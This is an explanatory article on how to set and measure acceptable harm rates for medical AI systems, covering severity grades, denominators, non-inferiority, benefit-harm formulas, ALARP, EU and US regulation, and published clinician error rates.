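# Safety thresholds for medical AI: how rare harmful advice should be before wider use

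## What a harm rate counts

A safety threshold for medical AI is a limit on how often a system may give dangerous advice and still go on to wider use. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on text to answer questions in ordinary language. They include chatbots open to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and tools that suggest tests and treatments to doctors. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in early 2026, KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health advice in the past year. Some of the answers could injure someone, as could some of the advice that doctors and nurses give, so a limit of zero would exclude every system and every clinician. A threshold therefore needs a number above zero, and the people who use that number have to agree on what it counts.

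### From an answer to an injury

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he believed bromide could replace chloride, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months. Bromide is toxic in such amounts. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital before his symptoms subsided.

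Several things could have prevented this injury. ChatGPT could have asked why he wanted to know, or warned him not to eat the substitute. The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody can say exactly what it said, and the swap he read about was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. But when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide, with a remark that context matters and no specific health warning. The man could have shown the advice to a doctor or pharmacist before he bought anything. He might also have gone to a clinic later, when he developed acne, fatigue and unsteadiness. Hospital staff and poison-control specialists caught the error only after he was injured. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional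 advice, which would add a check before users act on what they read.

Patient-safety researchers classify incidents by whether an error reaches the patient and whether it causes harm. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) defines these categories for the World Health Organization and shows how the same mistake, connecting a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line, can fall into any of three. If a nurse notices before the infusion starts, it is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood but it happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident.

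### Harmful outputs and their severity

A harmful output is advice from an AI system that could injure a patient if someone followed it, whether or not anyone does. The bromide answer, if the man remembered it correctly, was therefore harmful even before he bought anything. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same test for an "unsafe" answer. In one of its examples, GPT-4o, a 2024 model behind ChatGPT, was asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat. It suggested offering water, among other drinks, without taking the child's age into account. Because water can kill a young infant, the answer counts as unsafe even if the parent who asked has a healthy six-year-old.

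Hospitals usually classify harm by its actual effect on the patient. Under NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm*, staff grade that effect and do not speculate about worse harm that might have followed. If a nurse had stopped a mother from giving her baby the water, staff would grade the event "no physical harm", but a count of harmful outputs would still include the answer. Harm rates from hospital incident records are therefore not directly comparable with those from chatbot tests.

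The NHS grades severity by concrete criteria. Low physical harm needs extra observation or minor treatment and at most one visit. Moderate harm needs more care than that, but less than two weeks of additional hospital care and less than six months of further treatment. Harm is severe if it is permanent, needs immediate life-saving treatment, probably shortens the patient's life or adds more than two weeks in hospital, among other criteria. The last grade is fatal harm. By these criteria, the bromide poisoning was severe because the man spent three weeks in hospital, even though he improved.

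Grading an injury that has not happened is harder. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), raters assessed AI answers to eye-care cases. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.60 on whether an answer was harmful but only 0.37 on how severe the harm would be. A limit on severe harmful outputs thus depends partly on how the graders settle their disagreements. In *First, do NOHARM*, a set of test cases on advice to doctors, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) called an error severe only when all three of their physician raters did, which lowers the count.

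### Omission and commission

An error of commission is a recommendation that does more harm than good, and an error of omission leaves out an action the patient needed. Runciman and colleagues give the example of a bowel cancer screening programme that starts with a test for hidden blood in the stool. Going straight to a colonoscopy is an error of commission, and failing to arrange the stool test is an error of omission. Recommending bromide as a salt substitute is also an error of commission. Draelos and colleagues describe an error of omission in an answer Google's Gemini gave to a woman asking what to do after a miscarriage. The answer covered physical care and emotional healing but left out the symptoms that should send her to an emergency department, even though tissue remaining in the womb can lead to sepsis.

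Omissions are common, and a reader is unlikely to spot one because nothing in the text looks wrong. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omission and commission separately. The six models' average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, on a scale where an empty answer scored 4, while four of the models had average commission scores below 0.5. Omission was also the most frequent type of harm in the ophthalmology study. A harm rate that covers only bad recommendations would therefore miss much of the problem. But the number of omissions counted depends on how complete an answer is expected to be. Wu and colleagues note that their automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer had implied it.

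### Sensitivity, specificity and chance

Some systems only sort people, for instance into those who need urgent care and those who do not. Two figures describe their accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain. She refers 84 of every 100 patients with a true emergency, a sensitivity of 84%. She also refers 66 of every 100 without one, so her specificity is 34%. The 16 emergencies she misses are cases of under-triage, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than the condition needs.

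A harm rate depends on which patients it covers. If a nurse sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, 50 of whom have an emergency, and misses 8 of those emergencies, she has missed 16% of the emergencies but only 0.8% of all the patients she sees. She could miss none by referring everybody, but her specificity would then be zero and the emergency department would be crowded. Any system that sorts patients faces this trade-off, so a limit on missed emergencies means little without a limit on unnecessary referrals, and vice versa.

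Chance affects every measured rate. Draelos and colleagues had physicians rate 222 answers from each of four chatbots, in versions from late 2024. The physicians judged 11 answers (5.0%) unsafe for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest of the four. Another 222 questions of the same kind could easily have produced 7 or 15. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. For 11 in 222, it runs from roughly 3% to 9%, and the top of the range is called the upper confidence limit. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. It doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having a single physician judge each question, or the possibility that patients may type different questions from those in the test.

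### The denominator

A harm rate is a fraction, so "a 2% harm rate" is unclear without its denominator. A hypothetical chatbot shows why the denominator matters. In one year, 10,000 patients each ask it about two health problems, or cases, and get five answers per case, for a total of 20,000 cases and 100,000 answers. Physicians review all the answers and find 2,000 harmful ones. Because some cases contain more than one harmful answer, these come from 1,600 cases, involving 1,500 patients. Most of these patients ignore the bad advice, check it with someone, or follow it without being harmed, but 40 are injured.

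| Unit (invented example) | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2,000 | 100,000 answers | 2% |
| Cases with at least one harmful answer | 1,600 | 20,000 cases | 8% |
| Patients with at least one harmful answer | 1,500 | 10,000 patients | 15% |
| Patients with an injury from the advice | 40 | 10,000 patients | 0.4% |

A developer who advertised a 2% harm rate and a critic who warned of 15% would both be right. The chatbot would meet a 5% threshold if harm were counted by answers or injuries, but not if it were counted by cases or patients. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the errors cluster. The 2,000 harmful answers could all have gone to 200 patients, ten each, which is 2% of patients, or to 2,000 different patients, which is 20%. If each answer carried an independent 2% risk, about 18% of patients (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would receive at least one harmful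 answer among their ten.

The last row differs from the others because it counts injuries, which depend on what patients do as well as on what the system writes. Here there is one injury for every 50 harmful answers, and more cautious patients would change that figure even if the chatbot stayed the same. A threshold is meant to prevent injuries, but they are the hardest thing to count. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a catastrophe hardly anyone is likely to search the patient's chat history.

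Published studies use different denominators. Draelos and colleagues count answers, while Wu and colleagues count cases and warn that their rates are not real-world clinical event rates. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports the same models' errors both per graded item and per patient in one phase of care, such as treatment or follow-up. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites rates of hallucination (statements the model made up) from 1.47% to 61.6%, and differences in what researchers count may explain part of that range.

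A percentage also does not show the scale of use. Draelos and colleagues start from 43 million people in the United States who ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. At one question each, a 5% rate comes to more than 2 million unsafe answers a month. This estimate assumes that every chatbot does as well as the safest one in the study, and it does not measure how many people acted on the advice or came to harm.

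### Three uses

How many harmful outputs lead to injuries depends on who reviews the advice before it affects the patient. When a system advises a clinician, a trained person can catch the error. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a doctor asks whether a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma can continue immunotherapy after a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with protective medication. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a stronger answer, advising the doctor to withhold the dose and refer the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. A doctor who received the weaker answer would still have time to call the oncologist.

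US law takes this check into account. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from device rules, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*. One condition, quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and need not rely primarily on it.

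Clinicians do not catch every error, however. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions contained deliberate errors for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions had none. Tool design can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half the cases came with wrong suggestions. Physicians who also saw accuracy information and a traffic-light rating for each case did better than those who saw only the suggestions.

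When a system advises a patient, there may be nobody with medical training to check the advice. In KFF's poll, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. These figures may overstate how well follow-up protects patients, since a person can act on the advice before seeing a doctor.

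In the remaining use, the system's decision takes effect before anyone checks it, as when software renews a prescription by itself. A harmful output can be caught only later, by a pharmacist or an audit, or when the patient develops symptoms.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of cases contain a harmful output, that clinicians catch four in five of them, and that patients on their own catch three in ten. Harmful advice then gets through in 0.4% of the clinicians' cases, 1.4% of the patients' cases and 2% of the cases with no check. To keep that rate at 0.1% in all three settings, the system's own harm rate could be no higher than 0.5%, 0.14% and 0.1% respectively. This calculation is too simple, because people check less when they trust a system more. Wu and colleagues warn that errors may become harder to detect as systems improve.

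The stakes also vary. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* presents a framework from an international group of medical-device regulators that sorts software into four risk categories, based on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs care, drives it, or itself treats or diagnoses. The comparator, the care a patient would get without the AI system, varies too. About one in five of the AI health users in KFF's poll said that not having a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason they asked a chatbot, and for some of them the alternative may have been no advice at all.

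### Staged rollout

Developers and health services can limit the damage from an unknown harm rate through a staged rollout, in which each step adds patients or reduces human review. A hospital group might begin in one clinic, where a clinician approves every reply before the patient sees it. It might then extend the system to ten clinics, where clinicians read the replies the next day, and later to all its clinics, where they review a monthly sample. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move from reviewing each output to auditing the system, because clinicians cannot keep up with the volume.

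The threshold is the highest harm rate, for a stated severity and use, at which the system may move to the next step. A rate low enough for the first step may be too high for the next. In the first clinic, a harmful reply is a near miss if the clinician catches it, but in the ten clinics it reaches the patient before anyone reviews it. Less review also means that fewer harmful replies are found, so a falling count at a later step can mean that the system is safer or only that fewer people are checking.

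According to Arvidsson and colleagues, developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI today, and it is often unclear how much they consider what users want. The researchers surveyed Swedish physicians and members of the public, who wanted AI to be more accurate than the human clinicians in the survey's examples.

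## Four rules for setting an acceptable rate

A developer or health service can use four rules to decide whether a measured harm rate is low enough. It can compare the rate with a fixed ceiling, compare it with the rate in current care, weigh the harm against the benefit to patients, or ask whether the risk has been reduced as far as practicable. Applying each rule requires different facts, and a system can pass one rule but fail another.

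### A fixed ceiling for each severity

Under this rule, the people responsible agree on a limit for each grade of harm before testing starts. They might allow low harm in 5% of cases, moderate harm in 1% and severe harm in 0.05%. They need to measure only the system's own harm rate at each grade, so outsiders can easily check the result.

Makers of medical devices often use a similar grid. Rimsys' *ISO 14971 risk management for medical device manufacturers*, a guide from a software vendor, describes a matrix with the severity of harm on one axis and its probability on the other. Before 2019, manufacturers had little guidance on which combinations to accept, and they set different limits. A company can also rule out any risk of harm at a given severity. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on device regulation, gives the example of a policy that no device may carry a risk of catastrophic harm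 such as death, but warns that this could keep some products off the market.

The rule includes no reason for setting the limit on severe harm at 0.05% rather than 0.5%. A ceiling also doesn't account for benefits, so it could block a system that causes one severe injury for every ten it prevents. Testers also need many thousands of cases to tell a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%.

### No worse than current care

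Drug researchers often test a new treatment that they don't expect to work better than the old one. It may be cheaper or easier to take, and they want to show that patients lose little or nothing by switching. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new treatment can be and still count as "no worse".

For an AI system, the worsening is its harm rate minus the comparator's. The system passes if the upper confidence limit of that difference is below the margin. Suppose nurses give harmful advice in 3% of cases and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. A system with a measured rate of 3.1% passes if the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +0.4 points, but not if it runs from −0.8 to +1.0. This protects patients from the common mistake of concluding that the system and its comparator are equally safe because a small trial found no significant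 difference. A small trial gives a wide interval, which will usually extend past the margin.

To set an acceptable rate, researchers need the comparator's harm rate, measured in the same kind of patients and by the same graders. Published error rates for clinicians can't replace this measurement because they vary too much with the method of counting. Researchers also need to justify the margin by which the AI's rate may exceed the comparator's. A margin of half a percentage point allows one-sixth more harmful advice if the comparator's rate is 3%, but twice as much if it is 0.5%. People who want AI to be safer than clinicians, as the Swedish survey respondents did, would allow no margin and require a lower rate than the clinicians'.

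The rule accepts poor performance wherever current care is poor. It can also let standards slip over time. If each new system only has to come within half a percentage point of the one before it, four generations could take the harm rate from 3% to 5%, so researchers need to keep comparing new systems with the original comparator. *How accurate do you want it?* (Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza, 2020) proposes a stricter rule for diagnostic software, which requires a new system to be better than those already released. That prevents the slippage, but the result still depends on how good the earlier systems were.

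### More benefit than harm

A patient with no access to a doctor may benefit from a system even if it is a poor substitute for one. The benefit rule therefore compares the outcomes patients can expect with the system to those they can expect with the alternative they actually have.

Doctors have a formula for the same kind of choice. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Treatment helps if the patient has the disease and does harm if not. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

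p > H / (H + B)

The treatment threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the doctor should treat a patient with a 15% chance of disease even though the treatment will probably be unnecessary. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%.

The formula also applies to advice if p is the probability that the advice is sound. The advice is worth following when p is above H / (H + B), so the highest tolerable harm rate is B / (H + B). If sound advice gives the patient 1 unit of benefit and harmful advice does 19 units of harm, that rate is 1/20, or 5%. If the patient could have got most of the benefit elsewhere, so that the system's sound advice adds only 0.2 units, the tolerable rate falls to about 1%.

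US device law broadly follows this rule, since the FDA looks for probable benefits that outweigh probable risks. In *A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*, Khan and Seto (2023) apply a wider version to the decision to launch a medical AI product. Developers answer yes or no, with evidence, on whether the product is medically, economically and socially safe for patients, health professionals, industry and government. One of their examples is the Apple Watch, which can alert its wearer to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. False alarms made some users anxious, led to misdiagnoses in young adults who were unlikely to have the condition, and added to clinicians' work. Counting only the strokes prevented would have missed these harms.

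The main difficulty is that benefits and harms need a common unit. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years, but people disagree about how many mild injuries are as bad as one death. A system that helps most adults but endangers infants could also show a net benefit on average, which is a reason to calculate the net benefit separately for each group. A test that counts only harmful answers gives no estimate of benefit, so someone, often the developer, has to supply one.

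### The expected-harm formula

Systems produce mild and severe errors at different rates, and the harm side of the comparison has to combine them. Expected harm is the number of uses, times the rate at each severity, times the chance that someone acts on the advice before anyone catches the error, times a weight for severity, added up over the grades:

E = N × (r₁a₁w₁ + r₂a₂w₂ + r₃a₃w₃)

N is the number of cases, and the subscripts stand for low, moderate and severe harm, with fatal harm included in severe. For each grade, r is the harm rate per case, a is the chance that no one catches the advice and the patient acts on it, and w is the average loss when that happens, including patients who come to no harm.

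Take an invented chatbot that handles 100,000 cases a year for a health service. Its harm rates are 2% for low, 0.5% for moderate and 0.1% for severe harm. Patients act on half of the harmful advice at every grade, and the service has set the weights at 1, 10 and 100 points. Expected harm is then

100,000 × (0.02 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.001 × 0.5 × 100) = 8,500 points a year,

or 0.085 points per case. Severe outputs are the rarest, but they account for 5,000 of the 8,500 points.

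To turn the formula into a threshold, the service decides how much expected harm it will tolerate and solves for the rate it wants to limit. For severe harm, the highest tolerable rate is

r₃ = [E / N − (r₁a₁w₁ + r₂a₂w₂)] / (a₃w₃)

If the service will tolerate 6,000 points a year, E / N is 0.06. Low and moderate harm account for 0.035 of that, leaving 0.025. Dividing by 0.5 × 100 gives 0.0005, so severe outputs may occur in at most 0.05% of cases, half the chatbot's current rate.

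The limit depends heavily on the inputs. If a nurse checked the replies and patients acted on only 10% of the harmful ones, the limit would rise to 0.53%. If the service weighted a severe injury at 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would fall to 0.005%. If the chatbot handled 200,000 cases under the same yearly harm budget, low and moderate harm alone would exceed the budget, even with no severe harm. Setting the budget per case avoids this, but the service then accepts twice as much total harm when use doubles.

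Testers usually measure only the harm rates in the formula. Someone has to estimate how often patients act on bad advice, and the weights are value judgements. The formula is therefore most useful for making assumptions visible. Two people who disagree about a threshold can use it to see whether they disagree about the facts or about how bad a severe injury is.

### Risk as low as practicable

British safety law requires employers to keep many risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that this means taking a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets limits on the risk of death from work activities. Its 2001 guidance puts the highest tolerable risk at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000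 a year for the public. Employers below those limits generally still have to look for reasonable improvements.

Device makers use several versions of the rule. According to Agarwal, in *5 Elements of a Risk Management Policy*, a note in the ISO 14971 standard mentions ALARP and the similar "as low as reasonably achievable", as well as "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. EU device law uses the last of these. *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that manufacturers should keep adding safeguards until these no longer reduce the risk or start to worsen that balance. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers can't use cost as a reason to stop sooner. Suppose a developer could make its chatbot safer by paying a nurse to read every reply. Under ALARP it could refuse if the expense were grossly disproportionate,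 but under the EU wording it would have to argue that the review would hurt patients, for instance by delaying urgent advice.

To apply the rule, a developer needs a list of possible safeguards, with the effect and side effects of each. The developer doesn't need a precise harm rate, which is an advantage early in development. But the rule produces no number, so it cannot serve as a threshold by itself. A dangerous system passes if nobody knows how to improve it, and a very safe one fails if its developer has skipped an easy fix. Safeguards can also cause harm, for instance by making a chatbot so cautious that it tells everyone with a headache to go to hospital. A 2020 guest column in Outsourced Pharma complained that the EU's device regulations do not explain what a benefit-risk ratio is or how a manufacturer can tell that it has reduced a risk as far as possible.

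### One system under all four rules

The invented chatbot gives harmful advice in 2.6% of cases, if each case counts once at its worst grade. Suppose patients can also phone a nurse during the day. The nurses give harmful advice in 3% of cases: 2.5% low, 0.45% moderate and 0.05% severe. Patients act on half of this harmful advice, as they do with the chatbot's. At night there is no phone line, and people wait until morning. Sound advice from either source is worth 0.2 points per case on average, compared with waiting.

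The health service has set its ceiling for severe outputs at 0.05% and its non-inferiority margin at 0.5 percentage points. It runs a trial with 8,400 cases in each group. The developer knows that two extra questions about warning signs would cut severe outputs to 0.06% with little downside, but it has not added them.

| Rule | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Severe outputs in 0.1% of cases; the limit is 0.05% | Fails |
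| No worse than the nurses | 0.4 points better; upper confidence limit 0.1 points worse; the margin is 0.5 | Passes |
| More benefit than waiting until morning | Net gain of 0.115 points per case | Passes |
| More benefit than phoning a nurse | Net gain of 0.115 points, against 0.140 for the nurses | Fails |
| Risk as low as practicable | An easy safeguard is missing | Fails |

The nurses make more errors than the chatbot but only half as many severe ones, so their expected harm is lower, at 0.06 points per case compared with 0.085. The non-inferiority test didn't reflect this difference because it counted all harmful advice equally. Testing a separate margin for severe errors would have required a much larger trial, since in 8,400 cases the chatbot would make only about eight severe errors and the nurses about four.

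If the developer added the two questions, the chatbot would satisfy the ALARP rule but still exceed the ceiling. Its net gain of 0.135 points per case would be just below the nurses', so the benefit rule would support releasing it only at night. Under the ceiling, it could not be released even then, and patients would go without advice that helps them on average. A service that insists on the ceiling needs a reason to accept that loss, such as doubt about its estimate of the benefit.

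### What device regulations require

ISO 14971, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019), is the main international standard on risk management for medical devices. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO confirmed the 2019 edition as current in March 2025.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 combines two of the four rules. Risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and manufacturers must reduce them as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. The regulation gives no general figure for either requirement.

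The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a numeric threshold. Under Article 9, providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, must reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which providers must declare in the instructions for use. A provider of a high-risk diagnostic system will therefore need a number, but the Act lets the provider choose it. A general chatbot is usually not a medical device if its developer does not intend it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their health.

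These two articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, did not change their wording but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. The technical standards that would help companies comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, has appeared.

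The scope may still shrink. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside the high-risk category, according to RAPS's *EU commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*. A new paragraph in the Act allows limits on the use of Articles 9 to 15 where product law protects people at least as well, as shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. It has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with much lighter duties, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Life Sciences and Healthcare*. The proposal is part of a wider revision of device law, on which the European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

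In the United States, the FDA's guidance on benefit and risk lists factors for its reviewers to weigh, including the severity and likelihood of harm, the size of the benefit, the uncertainty of the evidence and the alternatives open to patients. It has no formula for combining them and no general limit on harm. The agency's 2026 guidance on decision-support software covers only which products count as devices, and error rate is not one of its criteria. A tool that falls outside the definition can therefore reach doctors without any FDA review of how often it is wrong.

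None of these texts sets a general numeric limit. Manufacturers choose the figure, regulators review the choice for products that need approval, and the public may never see it. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argue that the FDA's review before sale is necessary but not sufficient for AI, because the outputs of some systems vary or change after release. They want such devices retested periodically under an arrangement that keeps the manufacturer's acceptance criteria confidential, so a hospital could learn that a device had passed but not what the criteria were.

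### Two attempts to compute a minimum accuracy

Sternini and colleagues tried to set a numerical threshold, starting from the principle that software for more serious conditions should meet a stricter standard. They reviewed 59 papers on AI for psoriasis, knee osteoarthritis, breast cancer and influenza outbreaks, and recorded each system's accuracy and the words its developers used to describe it. Systems described in mildly positive words, such as "good" or "reliable", had an average accuracy of 82%. The researchers rounded this to a "die-roll" threshold of about 83%, which allows the software to be wrong as often as a die lands on any one number. They noted that doctors' diagnostic error was estimated at 13% to 15%, close to the 17% or so that this threshold allows.

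This figure describes what developers were willing to praise and doesn't measure what happens to patients. It is also an average of values ranging from 49% for psoriasis to 95% for breast cancer. Accuracy in the literature did not follow the researchers' own principle either. It averaged 86% across all the papers for psoriasis but only 76% for breast cancer, though sensitivity did rise with the seriousness of the condition. Setting a single threshold of 83% for every disease would abandon that principle and allow slightly more errors than the doctors in the comparison made.

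Tajima, in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a 2026 paper in JMIR Nursing, worked from a model of how people use advice:

error rate = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. It corresponds to the chance of acting on uncaught advice in the expected-harm formula, but here every error has the same weight. In the model, reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and task difficulty, and falls with the nurse's experience. To keep novice nurses' error rate on complex tasks below 10%, the AI needs an accuracy of about 0.89. For nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks, 0.81 is enough.

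The behavioural data come from three experiments outside medicine, in which 3,502 online workers used a computer's predictions to guess whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima took nine data points from these experiments, seven of them read by eye from published graphs. Tajima used them to set the baseline level of reliance and its link to accuracy, but assumed the effects of experience and difficulty. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative and not as standards for nursing. The paper's estimate that general-purpose language models are right 50% to 70% of the time on complex clinical tasks rests on studies from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

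For novices on complex tasks, though, the required accuracy depends almost entirely on the 10% target, which Tajima chose as one of four illustrative levels, and hardly at all on the data. In the model, these novices follow the AI about 94% of the time, so the required accuracy is 0.894, because 0.94 × (1 − 0.894) is just under 0.10. If they followed it every time, the required accuracy would be 0.90. With a 5% target, it is 0.95.

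How often nurses notice that the AI is wrong matters more. In one variant of the model, they reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In the basic model, the AI needs an accuracy of 0.78 to keep novices' errors on complex tasks below 20%. This falls to 0.52 when nurses correct about half of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed. To use the model, a hospital would need to measure how often its own staff notice wrong advice.

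Accuracy is also a poor substitute for a harm rate. It does not separate trivial mistakes from fatal ones, and it depends on how common the condition is. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with chest pain, 50 had an emergency. Software that told all 1,000 to go home would be 95% accurate, well above both thresholds, but would miss all 50 emergencies.

The basic model also assumes that a nurse who overrules the AI is always right. When Tajima dropped that assumption, the requirement for novices on complex tasks rose only a little, because they seldom overruled the AI. It reached 0.92 if their own judgement was right 60% of the time. Experienced nurses on simple tasks overrule the AI much more often, so their own mistakes add more to the error rate. Once their accuracy falls to 70%, even a perfect AI cannot bring the error rate below 10%.

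## How often clinicians err, and the numeric limits medicine already sets

To show that an AI system is no worse than current care, researchers have to know how often current care goes wrong. Published figures range from a small fraction of 1% to 69%, depending on what researchers count and where they look. These are observed rates, not limits agreed in advance. Doctors have set numeric limits on their own errors in only a few fields, including trauma care, mammography and the assessment of chest pain.

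### Outpatient diagnosis

Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, estimated that 5.08% of US adults, about 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. They counted an error when a clinician missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence. Most of the estimate comes from 212,165 primary care visits in two health systems. A computer search found 1,086 visits that were followed by an unplanned hospital stay within 14 days and 14,777 that were followed by another unscheduled visit. Reviewers then read samples of the records and found errors in 20.9% of the sampled visits before a hospital stay, 5.4% of those before a return visit and 2.1% of those followed by neither.

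Scaled to all visits, this came to about 5,126 errors among 81,483 patients, or 6.3%. The researchers multiplied that rate by 80.5%, the share of US adults who seek outpatient care in a year, and added 0.02 percentage points for missed colorectal and lung cancers.

The result rests on very few observed errors. About four-fifths of the 5,126 come from visits with no warning sign, where the reviewers found 13 errors in 614 records. Given sampling error in that group alone, the national figure could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 8%. Singh and colleagues think 5% is too low, because records omit some errors and their search was poor at finding diseases that develop slowly. The rate also depends on whether patients or visits are counted, since the same errors affect 6.3% of patients but only 2.4% of visits.

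Singh and colleagues say that about half of these errors could lead to severe harm, but that not everyone affected will be harmed. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* omits that qualification, citing the 12 million errors "with nearly half causing serious harm". Counts of actual harm are far lower. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of English general practices, cites a British estimate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year, about 60% of them from diagnostic error. That is roughly 21 cases of harm from diagnostic error per 100,000, compared with about 2,500 potentially severe errors per 100,000 in the US estimate. The two countries' health systems and the researchers' definitions differ, but much of the gap is probably because the US figure includes errors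 that could have caused harm but didn't.

### Serious harm and hospital care

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans each year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. More conservative assumptions gave 549,000. The researchers took 15 dangerous diseases, such as stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, and multiplied the number of new cases of each by published rates of misdiagnosis and of the death or permanent disability that followed. They then extrapolated to all other diseases. On average across these 15 diseases, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of cases ended in serious harm from the error.

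The 11.1% is a share of people who have a dangerous disease, so it is closer to a missed-case rate than to a share of all patients. It also averages over very different diseases. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for abscesses of the spine. The same article applies a rate to the wrong denominator. It multiplies a range of 5% to 20%, drawn from autopsies and expert opinion, by the 1.3 billion health care visits in the United States each year to get 65 to 260 million diagnostic errors, even though many of those visits involve no new diagnosis.

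Estimates for emergency departments are more contested. *Framing diagnostic error* cites a report led by Newman-Toker for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, which estimated that 5.7% of US emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% result in serious, preventable harm. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* notes that the report extrapolated its overall estimates from four small studies, all from outside the United States. That newer study used claims data from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, which cover far more patients. However, claims show which diagnoses doctors billed for, not what they could have known at the time, so the study can identify only potential errors.

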